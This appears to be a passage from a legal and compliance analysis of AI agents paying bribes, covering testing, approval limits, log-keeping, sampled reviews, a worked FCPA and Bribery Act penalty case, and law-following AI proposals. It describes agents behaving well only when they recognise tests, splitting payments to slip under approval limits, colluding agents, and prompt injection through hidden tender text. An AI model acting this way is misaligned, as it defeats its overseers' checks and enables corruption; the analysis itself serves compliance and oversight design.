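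Testing many versions of an agent can make a bad one look good by chance. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If the company tries 20 versions of its instructions, and each has that failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 percent. The company should retest a version that passes on new scenarios before relying on the result. It should also keep the failed results, because deleting them could look like an attempt to avoid knowing about the problem.

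### When the model recognises the test

An AI model might behave differently in tests than in use, as some Volkswagen diesel cars did. In 2015 American regulators found that Volkswagen had installed software in the cars that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model might come to behave this way without anybody intending it, for example because developers rewarded it for good behaviour in situations that looked like tests.

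Simulations contain plenty of clues that they are tests, such as hospitals that do not exist, instant replies and officials who ask for bribes more bluntly than real ones would. Suppose the model recognises nine in ten tests and always behaves well in those. Only 300 of the 3,000 tests then provide evidence about how it behaves at work, and the upper limit on its misconduct rate rises from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, or 100 violations in 10,000 transactions. If it recognises every test, the clean result provides no evidence about its behaviour there.

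A company cannot easily correct for this, because it does not know which tests the model recognised. If the model's written reasoning includes a remark such as "this looks like a test", the company should count that case separately. But models often leave out things that influenced them, so the absence of such a remark is only weak evidence that the model did not recognise the test.

More realistic tests help. The company can take records of real purchases and change one fact, such as who owns the supplier. It can also run the agent alongside its staff for a few months, letting the agent handle real enquiries and propose payments while a person decides whether to make them. The agent then has no simulation to recognise, although it may behave differently if it can tell that a person is checking. Real corrupt offers may also be too rare to reveal much in a few months. The company can also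 mix simulated suppliers into live work, as shops do with mystery shoppers, without sending false offers to real officials. Even with these tests, the company still needs to supervise the agent once it is in use.

### Limiting what the agent can do

An agent can easily get around a spending limit by splitting payments. If it needs approval for any payment above $10,000, it can pay a consultancy $15,000 in two parts, perhaps without intending to avoid the limit. The limit should therefore apply to the total paid to each payee, counting payees that share an owner or bank account as one. Even a low limit does not stop small bribes, such as those paid to Nigerian customs officials in the oil-services case.

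Human approval works if the approver has the time and information to refuse. A manager who approves 200 payments in an hour has 18 seconds for each, which allows only a superficial check. The approver should see who owns the payee, who recommended it and what work it has done, taken from the original records and not only from the agent's summary. Under its evaluation guidance, the Department of Justice considers whether people with approval authority know what misconduct to look for and when to escalate a concern. A company could test this by adding a few fake suspicious payments to the queue and counting how many the approver rejects or escalates.

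The company can also have one agent select payees and another pay them. Suppose the selecting agent chooses a corrupt payee once in 1,000 transactions, and the paying agent catches nine out of ten corrupt payees. If their mistakes are independent, a corrupt payment goes through once in 10,000 transactions. But if both agents run on the same model and read the same misleading summary, the rate might stay close to one in 1,000.

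To get most of the benefit, the paying agent should collect its own evidence, such as company register entries and proof that someone did the work, and preferably run on a different model. The company should also restrict what the two agents can send each other. In the *Sticky Collusion* experiment, pairs of agents used to ignoring a rule went on ignoring it. For some checks, such as comparing payees with an approved list, ordinary software is better than a second agent because it cannot be persuaded.

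### Keeping records

Under the December memo, prosecutors should ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided and did, and of what the system did. One example of a choice they should examine is zero data retention, under which the model provider does not store the model's inputs or outputs. They should ask whether that choice was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. Robinson adds that they may ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies.

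A deployer can use zero data retention and still keep its own copies. For each payment, it needs a record of the agent's instructions and permissions at the time, the model version, the information the agent retrieved, the actions it took, and any alerts or approvals. It should store these records where the agent cannot alter them. Privacy law may require the company to delete some personal data, and prosecutors have yet to show how they will treat a company that deleted records for that reason. The company's position would be easier to defend if it kept payment records longer than chat logs and limited access to a few people.

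The memo weakens the incentive to keep no logs, but does not remove it.

### Reviewing a random sample

Checking every payment by hand would cancel much of the benefit of using an agent, so many companies will review a sample. Suppose the scanner company reviews 5 percent of payments at random and its reviewers recognise 80 percent of the corrupt ones they see. Each corrupt payment then has a 4 percent chance of being caught. With 40 corrupt payments, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.96^40, or about 80 percent.

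If 40 payments were corrupt, the company would catch fewer than two on average, and there would be an even chance that it would miss all of the first 17. If only ten were corrupt, the number that 3,000 clean tests could not rule out in 10,000 transactions, the chance of catching any would be about 34 percent. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the company would have to review almost a third of all payments.

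The calculation also assumes that reviewers have a separate chance of recognising each bad payment. They may instead miss a whole method of bribery, such as paying for convincing reports on research that nobody did. If reviewers have an 80 percent chance of recognising the method, and then catch every example they see, the chance of finding at least one of 40 falls from 80 to about 70 percent. More reviews would not reduce the remaining risk much, but using reviewers with different training might.

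A company is much more likely to catch a corrupt payment if it concentrates its reviews where the risk is. Suppose that 500 of its 10,000 payments go to new foreign intermediaries, and that these include seven of the ten corrupt payments. If the company uses 400 of its 500 reviews on this group, its chance of catching at least one corrupt payment rises from 34 percent to over 99 percent. But if all ten are among the other 9,500 payments, the remaining 100 reviews have only about an 8 percent chance of catching any. The company should therefore keep some reviews random, and reassess where the risk is if they find corruption.

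### Responding to a flag

Suppose a reviewer flags the $15,000 payment to the consultancy owned by the hospital director's brother. The company should stop further payments to the consultancy and suspend the payment authority of the agent and any copies running on the same instructions. It should not delete the agent or revise its instructions yet, because either could destroy evidence.

The company should then preserve the agent's logs, stored memory and settings, and the messages of the employees who managed it, and ask the vendor in writing to keep its records and the model version. This is urgent if the company deletes logs after 30 days, because the logs of a payment made five weeks earlier will already be gone.

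The investigation should establish whether any person wanted or suspected the bribe, because the company's liability under the FCPA's bribery ban largely depends on that. The sales manager who set the agent's target should not run the investigation. Investigators should work from the logs and not rely on the agent's own explanation. They should also look for other corrupt payments. If a review catches 4 percent of such payments on average, one discovery is a reason to look for about two dozen more, though it may be the only one.

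To correct the problem, the company has to find what allowed it. The cause might be an impossible target or the agent's ability to add new payees, and adding "never pay an official's relatives" to the instructions would fix neither. After any change, the company should test the agent again on new scenarios. If its books record the payment as market research, it has to correct them. It also has to decide whether to keep the hospital contract, because keeping it after learning of the bribe could amount to ratifying the payment.

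Finally, the company must decide whether to tell the authorities. American law does not generally require a company to report its own bribery to prosecutors, though a listed company may have to tell its investors. Under the December memo, as Smalley reports, detection that leads to prompt correction and self-reporting can strongly support a finding that a compliance programme worked, and self-reporting can reduce the penalty. But a report may lead to investigations in several countries, possibly over a payment that was not a crime because no human intended it. The company should still decide early, because the accounting provisions may apply in any case and it gets less credit for reporting something that a journalist is about to publish.

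### How checks become a formality

In a second version of the imaginary immigration contract, the company sells through a distributor, which wants an unusually large discount and says the ministry would like a particular local partner to do some of the work. The finance officer cannot get a clear explanation for either. The compliance officer hires investigators, who discover that the partner has no industry experience and has set up an offshore shell company, and that one of its owners was the college roommate of a senior ministry official.

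Both officers approve the deal anyway. The sales executive has told them that it is the region's most important contract, and that the questionnaires and contract terms make the distributor and the partner responsible for acting ethically. The two firms use some of the money to bribe ministry officials. Under the Department of Justice guide, these checks are incomplete because the officers found serious red flags and never resolved them. The checks would also help a prosecutor show what the company knew when it approved the deal.

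Approval of an AI agent's payments can also become a formality. A manager may read the first 500 proposed payments, find nothing wrong and then approve the rest without looking. The company would still have a record of a human approving every payment, and might believe it was supervising the agent.

A vendor can complete a questionnaire without checking anything. If the scanner company asks whether the vendor's agent complies with anti-bribery law, the vendor will say yes. It would be better to ask which model version the vendor tested, in which scenarios and with how many failures, and then to run 100 tests with the company's own instructions. Suppose the vendor reports a misconduct rate below 0.1 percent and the company finds two violations in its 100 tests. At the vendor's rate, the chance of finding two or more would be less than 1 in 200, so the vendor's figure almost certainly does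 not describe the agent as the company uses it.

A single check before deployment goes out of date quickly, since a new model, tool, sales target or country can change what the agent does. Under the Department of Justice's evaluation guidance, prosecutors consider whether a company's periodic reviews rely on a "snapshot" or on continuous access to operating data. A company has less excuse for failing to recheck an AI agent after a change than for failing to recheck a consultant, because it can rerun its tests on the agent overnight, while repeating a background check takes days and may annoy the consultant.

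Companies also deliberately weaken checks that slow down sales. One California-based company discovered corrupt payments while buying a majority stake in a joint venture, then introduced its controls only "halfway" so as not to "choke the sales engine". The payments continued, and the company was liable under the accounting provisions. A deployer that bought an agent for speed faces the same temptation, because every approval step slows the agent down.

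Thorough checks can protect a company even when they fail to uncover a bribe. An American financial institution investing in a Shanghai property project checked government records, visited its state-owned partner's offices, phoned them under a pretext and interviewed managers of the companies the partner used for the deal. It still did not learn that a Chinese official personally owned nearly half of one of those companies, largely because the official, a lawyer and the institution's own executive lied about who owned it. The Department of Justice and the SEC took no action against the institution, and the executive pleaded guilty to conspiring to evade its controls. A deployer that had checked its AI agent as carefully could ask for similar treatment, although prosecutors might have no guilty executive to charge instead.

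## A worked case from payment to penalty

This case is invented. An American exporter of medical equipment has 600 employees, shares listed in New York and a sales branch in London. It lets an AI agent pursue hospital tenders abroad and pay up to $25,000 at a time without approval. In 2027 the agent bids for five contracts with a state hospital group, worth $800,000 each. It hires a local adviser at 12 percent of the contract value, where 4 percent is usual, and pays him in 40 instalments of $12,000, eight for each contract. That comes to $480,000, which is $320,000 more than the usual fee. The exporter wins all five contracts and makes a $900,000 profit on them after all costs, including the adviser's fee.

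The adviser is the brother of the hospital group's procurement chief, and he passes part of his fee to the chief in return for the contracts. The agent comes across the relationship early and notes it in its log, but has no information about what the adviser does with the money. Nobody at the exporter reads the note. Every payment is well below the $25,000 limit, but a limit on the total paid to each payee would have held the third payment for approval.

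What the law makes of this depends on what people at the exporter did.

### Nobody looked

Suppose first that managers gave the agent a sales target and read its monthly totals, but it never occurred to anyone to open the log.

The $480,000 counts as the exporter's own payment whether a court treats the agent as a tool or as an employee, because the agent stayed within its spending authority and was working for the exporter. But no employee suspected a bribe, so prosecutors cannot prove the exporter's knowledge or corrupt intent through its staff.

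They might do better with the adviser. He is human, he meant to bribe his brother, and he did it to win contracts for the exporter. If he was the exporter's agent in the legal sense, vicarious liability could attribute both his act and his intent to the company. After the Hoskins case, whether he was an agent depends on whether the exporter had a right to control him. An AI agent that tells an adviser every morning whom to visit and what to say may control him more closely than a busy sales manager would. No court seems to have decided whether control exercised through software counts.

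The note in the log is less useful to prosecutors than it looks. A civil court might impute knowledge of it to the exporter, but that would establish only that the exporter knew it was paying the procurement chief's brother three times the usual rate, and the court would still have to infer the bribe.

British prosecutors have an easier case. The adviser is a person who performs services for the exporter, and the London branch brings the exporter within section 7 of the Bribery Act. If prosecutors prove that he bribed his brother to win business for the exporter, the exporter has to show that its procedures were adequate. It has almost no evidence of that, because it did not check the adviser or read the log. The SEC would also have a good civil claim under the accounting provisions, because the same software chose the payee, agreed the fee and released the money.

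### A manager muted the alert

Now suppose the exporter has a monitoring program. After the second payment, but before the hospital group awards any contract, the program alerts the regional sales manager that the adviser appears to be the procurement chief's brother and that his fee is three times the usual rate. She mutes alerts about this payee but keeps reading the others. The agent makes the remaining 38 payments, which total $456,000.

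If she thought a bribe was very probable, she knew of it under the FCPA's definition, and muting the alerts is probably the kind of active step that *Global-Tech* requires. Jurors could infer corrupt intent from her letting the payments continue while she waited for the contracts. Vicarious liability then attributes her state of mind to the exporter, so prosecutors don't need the log or an argument about the adviser's status. They could also charge her personally, and she could face up to five years in prison. Muting the alerts may be a separate crime if she knowingly circumvented the exporter's internal controls.

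In Britain, section 7 applies as before. It is less clear whether the exporter also committed bribery itself. A regional sales manager may not be senior enough for the senior-manager rule. Prosecutors would also have to prove that she took part in a bribe and intended it, and suspicion may not be enough for that.

### A careful firm

In the last version, the exporter ran 3,000 realistic tests on the agent without finding a bribe. Before the first payment, a compliance officer checked the adviser and called his references. The adviser signed a false declaration that he had no relatives at the hospital group, and said his fee included training the hospitals' staff. The agent discovered the relationship a few weeks later. The exporter's reviewers read a random 5 percent of payments and the matching log entries. By bad luck, they caught nothing until the fortieth payment. The exporter then stopped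 using the adviser and began an investigation.

No employee knew about the bribe, but the American argument about the adviser remains available, because careful supervision is not a defence to vicarious liability. The SEC would find it harder to show that the controls were unreasonable, but it could still object that the books record a partly corrupt payment as an adviser's fee.

The exporter has a real chance of succeeding with the section 7 defence. The defence's weak point is that the word "brother" was in the log for months, and a program could have searched every entry overnight. Jurors may wonder why the company chose to read only 5 percent of the entries when it could search them all. The exporter can reply that nobody would have known which words to search for until the bribe was discovered, though words for an official's relatives are fairly obvious search terms.

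| Step | Nobody looked | Manager muted the alert | Careful firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: the firm's own act | The firm's payment, but no employee had corrupt intent. Unsettled whether the adviser's intent counts | The firm's, through the manager | As when nobody looked, including the unsettled point |
| US: knowledge | Not proved through staff | Probably proved | Not proved through staff |
| US: imputing the agent's log | Unsettled in civil cases, unlikely in criminal ones | Not needed | Unsettled in civil cases, unlikely in criminal ones |
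| US: failure to prevent | No such offence | No such offence | No such offence |
| US: accounting controls (civil) | Probably liable | Probably liable | Unsettled, but probably not liable |
| UK: the firm's own act and knowledge | Not liable, since no senior manager took part | Unsettled: her seniority and her intent | Not liable |
| UK: imputing the agent's log | Does not replace a senior manager's state of mind | Does not replace a senior manager's state of mind | Does not replace a senior manager's state of mind |
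| UK: failure to prevent | Liable | Liable | Unsettled: the defence could succeed |
| UK: accounting controls | Not in the Bribery Act | Not in the Bribery Act | Not in the Bribery Act |

### Calculating the American penalty

Suppose an American court convicts the exporter of bribery because of the muted alert. The judge must calculate a fine range under the federal sentencing guidelines but may then depart from it. The calculation starts with an offence level, which measures how serious the crime was.

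| Element | Levels |
|---|---|
| Bribery by someone who is not a public official | 12 |
| More than one bribe | +2 |
| Benefit of more than $750,000 | +14 |
| Official in a high-level decision-making position | +4 |
| Total | 32 |

The exporter could dispute some of this. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), instalments paid for a single act count as one bribe. The 40 payments therefore probably count as five bribes, because the hospital group awarded five contracts in separate tenders. The four-level increase for a senior official depends on whether the procurement chief decided who won, or had substantial influence over the decision. If he only processed the paperwork, the total falls to 28.

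The benefit is the profit on the contracts before deducting the bribe. Adding the adviser's whole fee back to the $900,000 gives $1.38 million, still in the same band. Appeal courts have deducted only direct costs, such as parts and shipping, so a judge might also add back the contracts' share of rent and other overheads. If that share were more than $620,000, the benefit would exceed $2 million and the offence level would rise to 34.

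The base fine is usually the largest of the company's gain, a measure of the harm, and an amount from a table. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) raised the table's amounts for inflation from 1 November 2026. The new amount at level 32 is $40 million, about 44 times the exporter's profit. It would be $15 million at level 28 and $70 million at level 34. For bribes paid before November 2026, courts use the older table, which gives $30 million at level 32.

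The next step is to calculate a culpability score under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025). Every company starts with 5 points. The exporter gets 2 more because it has at least 50 employees and someone with substantial authority was "willfully ignorant" of the offence. The guidelines define this phrase more loosely than the FCPA defines knowledge. She meets the guidelines' definition because she knew of circumstances that would lead a reasonable person to investigate and did not do so. The exporter has no earlier convictions and did not obstruct the investigation, so its score is 7.

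A score of 7 means multiplying the base fine by 1.4 for the bottom of the range and 2.8 for the top, which gives $56 million to $112 million. The court adds any profit the company has not already given up, here $900,000.

No court could impose that much on a single bribery count. According to *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (Nobles and Maistrellis, 1995), Congress raised the maximum fine for a company from $1 million to $2 million in 1988 and has not raised it since. A court can instead impose a fine of up to twice the gain from the offence, but that would not change the figure much here. When the bottom of the guideline range is above the legal maximum, the maximum becomes the guideline fine.

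The result therefore depends heavily on how many counts prosecutors prove. With one count per contract, the maximum fine is $10 million, and the exporter would pay $10.9 million including the forfeited profit. With one count for each of the 38 payments made after the alert, the maximum is $76 million and the fine range is $56 million to $76 million, plus the profit. Once a fine reaches the maximum, prosecutors need a separate forfeiture order to recover the $900,000. A judge might well find $56 million excessive for a $900,000 profit, and can also reduce a fine that would threaten the exporter's survival.

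The score is also lower for companies that replace staff with software. A human who could negotiate prices and knew about the brother would count as someone with substantial authority and add 2 points. The guidelines reserve that category for individuals, so an AI agent with the same authority and information adds none. They also measure company size by number of employees, so if the exporter did the same business with 45 employees and more AI agents, the manager's conduct would add only 1 point.

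### What compliance, reporting and cooperation change

The guidelines subtract 3 points for an effective compliance programme. They separately subtract 5 points if the company promptly reports the offence, cooperates fully and accepts responsibility, 2 if it cooperates and accepts responsibility but did not report the offence, or 1 if it only accepts responsibility.

| What the exporter did | Score | Guideline range | With 5 counts | With 38 counts |
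|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 7 | $56m–$112m | $10m | $56m–$76m |
| Accepted responsibility | 6 | $48m–$96m | $10m | $48m–$76m |
| Also cooperated | 5 | $40m–$80m | $10m | $40m–$76m |
| Had an effective programme only | 4 | $32m–$64m | $10m | $32m–$64m |
| Reported, cooperated and accepted responsibility | 2 | $16m–$32m | $10m | $16m–$32m |
| Did all of these and had an effective programme | −1 | $2m–$8m | $2m–$8m | $2m–$8m |

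With five counts, the credits change the guideline fine only if the exporter gets all of them, because every other range starts above $10 million.

The programme credit would be hard to get here. When someone with substantial authority was willfully ignorant of the offence, the guidelines presume that the programme was ineffective unless the exporter can show otherwise. The exporter could argue that the monitoring program worked and that one sales manager defeated it by muting its alerts. Prosecutors would reply that she should not have been able to mute alerts about her own deals. If the head of sales had muted them, the exporter would lose the credit unless it met several conditions, including finding the offence through its own programme before outsiders did and reporting it promptly.

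Sentenced companies almost never receive these larger credits. In the U.S. Sentencing Commission's figures for fiscal 2025, courts applied the fine rules to 36 organisations. One got credit for its compliance programme, none for reporting itself, and 15 for cooperating. Reporting can still help, because companies that report a crime often avoid being sentenced at all and so do not appear in these figures.

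### When prosecutors decline to charge

Prosecutors can resolve a case against a company without a trial. They can decline to prosecute. They can also sign a non-prosecution agreement, under which they file no charges if the company keeps its promises, or a deferred prosecution agreement like the one Ultra made in Britain. Or the company can plead guilty, in which case it has a conviction and may lose government contracts. BizJet, the aircraft-maintenance company, made a three-year deferred prosecution agreement in 2012 and paid an $11.8 million penalty, according to Morrison Foerster.

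In March 2026 the Department of Justice published its first department-wide policy on these choices, covering nearly all corporate crime except antitrust violations. Under an October memo, the department's new Fraud Division must also follow the department-wide rules, according to MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations*.

Prosecutors will generally decline to prosecute a company that voluntarily reports the misconduct, cooperates fully and corrects the problem in good time, provided there are no aggravating circumstances. The law firm Davis Polk gives pervasive or egregious misconduct and repeat offending as examples of aggravating circumstances, and notes that prosecutors may decline even in those cases. If they decline, the company pays no fine and has no outside monitor, but it must still give up its profit from the misconduct.

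The exporter could qualify even though its manager muted the alert, because she acted alone and the company has no prior record. It would then pay $900,000 instead of at least $10.9 million. On those figures, reporting is cheaper if prosecutors would otherwise have more than about an 8 percent chance of finding out and winning (0.9 ÷ 10.9). The real threshold is probably higher, because an investigation is expensive and reporting in Washington may lead to a section 7 case in London, where the American decision does not protect the exporter.

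If an engineer complains internally about the muted alert and also goes to the authorities, the exporter can still qualify for a declination by reporting within 120 days of the internal complaint (Baker Botts, *One Policy For All*, 2026). If it waits until a journalist calls, it has probably missed its chance under the ordinary rule.

The exporter might still get "near-miss" treatment, which the policy offers to companies that report in good faith but do not fully qualify. This normally means a non-prosecution agreement of less than three years, no monitor, and a penalty 50 to 75 percent below the bottom of the guideline range. With credit for cooperating, the exporter's range starts at $40 million on 38 counts, so it would pay $10 million to $20 million. On five counts it would pay $2.5 million to $5 million. No court has decided the number of counts in a settlement, so the lawyers would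 argue about it. For companies that qualify for neither outcome, prosecutors choose the settlement's form, length and penalty, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Announces First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

The first near-miss agreement under the policy came in October 2026. Extreme Networks, which makes networking equipment, had sold to a Russian weapons manufacturer owned by a sanctioned entity, and reported this only when it expected press coverage. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026) reports a fine of $487,860.92 and forfeiture of the same amount. The exporter in this worked case should expect a larger fine, because its range is so high due to the table of base fines, which does not apply to export-control offences.

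### Facts that would reverse the results

If nobody looked at the log, the exporter probably escapes an American bribery conviction. An email in which a manager asks colleagues not to open the log until the tenders are over could change that, because it would suggest that somebody suspected a bribe and avoided confirming it. The exporter could also be convicted on the basis of the adviser's intent, rather than a manager's, if prosecutors proved that it had a right to direct his work. The civil accounting claim would fail if the exporter were privately owned and had no securities or reporting duties that brought it under the SEC's rules.

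If the adviser had kept all the money and never offered his brother anything, the exporter would not be liable under section 7, because there would have been no bribe to prevent. The exporter could still be liable in the United States if its manager had muted the alert, since a court convicted the New York property broker even though the middleman kept the cash.

The case against the manager depends on what she believed. If the program had sent her 60 false alerts about shared surnames that month, she may have believed this one was another coincidence. She would then not have known of a bribe, so the American bribery case against the exporter would again depend on the adviser. She would lose that defence if she had written to a colleague, "this one is real, but we need the contract".

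The careful firm could lose its section 7 defence if an engineer had offered to search the logs for officials' relatives and a manager had refused because the search might delay the bids. Its position in the United States would change if a reviewer had flagged the tenth payment and a manager had thought it was very probably a bribe but let the other 30 go ahead to protect the contracts. From the eleventh payment onwards, the exporter would be in the same position as if the manager had muted an alert.

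## Where AI agents differ from human intermediaries

The exporter in the worked case had a human adviser whom prosecutors could charge. If its AI agent had bribed the procurement chief directly, prosecutors would have had no intermediary to jail, sue or question. This would remain true even if a statute solved the separate problem of the lack of a guilty mind.

### No intermediary to punish or question

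A consultant who pays a bribe risks prison, lawsuits and a ban from public contracts. These risks may stop him even when his client would gladly take a contract won by bribery. If he is caught, prosecutors can offer him a lighter sentence for testifying against the client. Viktor Kozeny's Swiss lawyer had already pleaded guilty when he told jurors about the walk in Baku with Frederic Bourke.

None of this works on software. As Blycha and colleagues note, an AI system has no body to lock up and no feelings for a punishment to affect. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, adds that it is unclear what a court would be punishing. If the court bans one running copy of an agent, the user can start another, while banning the whole model also punishes every other firm that uses it. Banning an agent's credentials may not help either, because the agent could copy itself under new ones. *A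 Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares this to a "phoenix company", which owners set up to escape the liabilities of an old one.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that the law will have to punish AI agents themselves. They compare the alternative to a legal system that could hold only Wal-Mart liable when one of its employees goes on a murderous rampage. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", which AI agents would run and humans would own. It would hold money and computing power in its own name, so a fine would reduce the resources its agents need for their goals and give them a reason to obey the law. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) explains that the owners would have to disclose who they are.

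This might deter an agent that manages its own budget for years. A sales agent whose task ends when the hospital signs has much less to lose from a fine two years later. The owners also decide how much money the agent holds, and *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that injured people could end up suing AI defendants with no assets. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests requiring registered capital or insurance, modelled on the Roman *peculium*, a fund that capped the owner's liability at its value. But if the fund holds $100,000 and a bribe earns the owner $900,000, the owner still gains $800,000 after losing the whole fund. For bribery, then, deterrence still has to come from penalties on the deployer and its staff.

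An AI agent's logs can partly make up for the loss of a human intermediary's testimony, which prosecutors can't always get anyway. Many intermediaries live abroad, and some, like Kozeny, never appear in court. An agent's logs are usually on the servers of the deployer or its vendor. American companies have no privilege against self-incrimination, so prosecutors can demand the logs. American courts also generally don't treat a machine's output as hearsay, because hearsay is a statement by a person, but they have rarely considered text written by an AI model.

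An AI agent's log covers only what passed through the system, and nobody can cross-examine it. A human consultant can describe a lunch at which a sales manager hinted that a hospital director expected something. A manager who wants software to pay a bribe has to communicate that to it, which usually leaves a record. But if the manager only set a high target and hoped the agent would pay a bribe to meet it, the log may not show that intent, and there may be no witness who can describe it.

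### Requiring AI agents to follow the law

If punishment cannot deter software, developers could build software that refuses to break the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring this, at least where the stakes are high. It contrasts law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principals and willing to break the law for them. A competent henchman would avoid an obvious bribe, because a conviction would hurt its principal, but might pay one that nobody was likely to discover.

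Because the law currently imposes no duties on software, *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe 2025) compares telling AI agents to follow the law with telling cows to follow it. It therefore proposes making AI agents "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights. Lawmakers could enforce those duties through the people who develop, supply or deploy the agents. They could require developers to take reasonable care that their agents follow the law, impose strict liability on anyone who supplies an agent that would break the law on its principal's orders, or require agents to pass a test before deployment.

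O'Keefe and colleagues are most confident about requiring such tests for AI agents used by governments. They are unsure about private firms, where requiring approval could slow innovation and restrict personal liberty. A milder rule would require developers to disclose which laws they instruct their agents to follow and how reliably the agents follow them. That information would help a company choose an AI sales agent.

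When a firm replaces a human consultant with an AI agent, it loses someone who can refuse to pay a bribe. The proposal would make up for that loss. In the dice experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people refused to cheat far more often than GPT-4 did. It is unclear whether developers can build an agent that is as reluctant as a person.

In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) has few doubts about the proposal's legal side. British authorised unit trusts, a type of investment fund, already hold separate assets and answer to a regulator without being legal persons. The technical side is harder because an agent may appear law-abiding only in tests, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". An official certificate would make this problem worse if companies relied on it instead of supervising the agent.

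Hernandez Delgado also asks whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that follows only the letter of a ban on paying officials might donate to a charity run by the hospital director's wife. To see why this could be a bribe, the agent has to understand the ban's purpose, which requires some of the moral judgement that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid by relying on law.

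More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), one concern was that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. Bribery law raises a more practical difficulty, because the UK's Bribery Act has no equivalent of the FCPA's exemption for small payments that speed up routine services. An agent working for an American company with a London branch would have to recognise that both laws apply and refuse to pay $20 to have a container of scanners released.

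The harder cases depend on facts the agent doesn't have. A 12 percent fee to an official's brother may be legal if he does honest work for it. An agent that refuses every doubtful consultant will lose legitimate business, but one that pays unless it is certain the payment is a bribe is not much better than one that pays bribes when told to. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how much legal risk an agent should take. They present their proposal as a complement to liability for principals, and for bribery it could only be a complement.

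### An intermediary with no income

A corrupt consultant usually keeps part of the money. Investigators can look for a new house or an unexplained bank balance, and his profit helps explain to a jury why he did it. An AI agent has no bank account of its own and buys nothing for itself, so investigators and juries would not have this evidence of personal gain.

Using an AI agent may also make a bribe look cheaper. Suppose a human sales agent would normally earn 3 percent on a $50 million contract, and an official wants 2 percent. If the company pays the bribe through the sales agent, his commission has to rise to 5 percent, or $2.5 million, and a commission that unusually high is a red flag. If an AI agent wins the contract and pays the official through a shell consultancy, the company spends only $1 million, which is $500,000 less than an honest sale through the human agent. An auditor who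 compares selling costs with the usual rate will see a saving. To find the bribe, the auditor would have to check who received the money and what they did for it.

Investigators can still look for the money on the official's side, because the official has to receive it somehow. They can also look for a motive inside the company. The sales manager who set the agent's target may have earned a bonus on the contract, and the company earned the profit. Since the agent gains nothing for itself, the deployer will seldom be able to use the adverse-interest exception.

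### The same model in many firms

Suppose 200 companies each hire a different consultant, and each consultant has an independent 1 percent chance of paying a bribe this year. On average, two consultants will pay a bribe, and almost never more than ten. Now suppose all 200 companies use AI agents built on one model, and there is a 1 percent chance that an update this year will cause every copy to pay bribes. The average is still two companies a year, but in 99 years out of 100 no company's agent pays a bribe, and in the remaining year all 200 do.

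When one company's consultant pays a bribe, a competitor learns very little about its own consultant. But once it is public that a flaw led one company's AI agent to pay a bribe, other companies using copies of that agent have a specific reason to check theirs and can hardly claim to be surprised by the flaw. Whether the news also makes them aware of a high probability of a bribe depends on how reliably the flaw produces bribes and whether they use the agent in a similar way.

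Failures that happen together are also difficult to insure. An insurer with 200 customers using the same model would have to hold enough money to pay all their claims at once. Some participants at the Cambridge workshop doubted that liability would make AI companies safer, because insurers would pay many of the claims. Insurance encourages care only if insurers can price the risk accurately or help reduce it, and it does not seem to have improved cybersecurity practices much.

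Scale can make conduct harmful even if nothing has gone wrong with the model. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) observes that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful when AI systems take them at great speed or scale. A sales representative who sends a purchasing officer a $40 fruit basket is probably just being polite. An AI agent could send one to 20,000 purchasing officers, each timed to arrive the week before a tender. A law that assesses each gift separately might permit all of them.

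The shared model also has an advantage, because companies can pool their test results. If one company runs 15 tests without a violation, it can say with 95 percent confidence only that the misconduct rate is below about 18 percent. If all 200 companies run 15 different tests each and none finds a violation, that upper limit falls to about 0.1 percent. This works only if they use the same model version with similar instructions and tools, and a clean record in booking hotels is still weak evidence of how an agent will deal with a ministry.

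### Agents that outsiders can manipulate

An outsider can manipulate an AI agent by putting instructions in the text it reads, a technique called prompt injection. Outsiders also deceive human employees, so the problem is not entirely new to the law.

In 2018 the SEC reported on nine listed companies that had lost nearly $100 million to emails from fraudsters posing as executives or suppliers. It brought no charges against the companies, but warned others to take such fraud into account when designing their accounting controls. A deployer could ask for similar leniency if its agent fell for a new trick, but would have a weaker case if the trick had been publicly known for a year.

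The comparison works best when the text that deceived the AI agent would also have deceived a careful employee. Suppose a tender document falsely states that foreign bidders must hire a particular licensed adviser, and the hospital director wrote this requirement to channel money to himself. An employee who believed it and hired the adviser would not have acted corruptly. The company should have the same excuse if its AI agent made the mistake.

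Now suppose the director hides the instruction in white text on a white background. No employee would have seen it, so the company is exposed to this trick only because it uses software. O'Keefe and colleagues mention that an employer can be liable for negligently placing an employee with known dangerous propensities where he could foreseeably injure someone. Similarly, a deployer that lets an agent read strangers' documents and pay new suppliers should have to show that it took precautions, such as requiring a separate check on any payee found in an outsider's document. Being deceived would still be a good defence to a charge of intentional bribery, but it would be weaker evidence that the company's controls were reasonable.

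A third version involves no deception. The director writes, "Hire my brother and the contract is yours", and the agent hires him. This is an ordinary request for a bribe, and an employee who agreed to it would be guilty of bribery. A deployer shouldn't be able to call it manipulation just because the agent is software.

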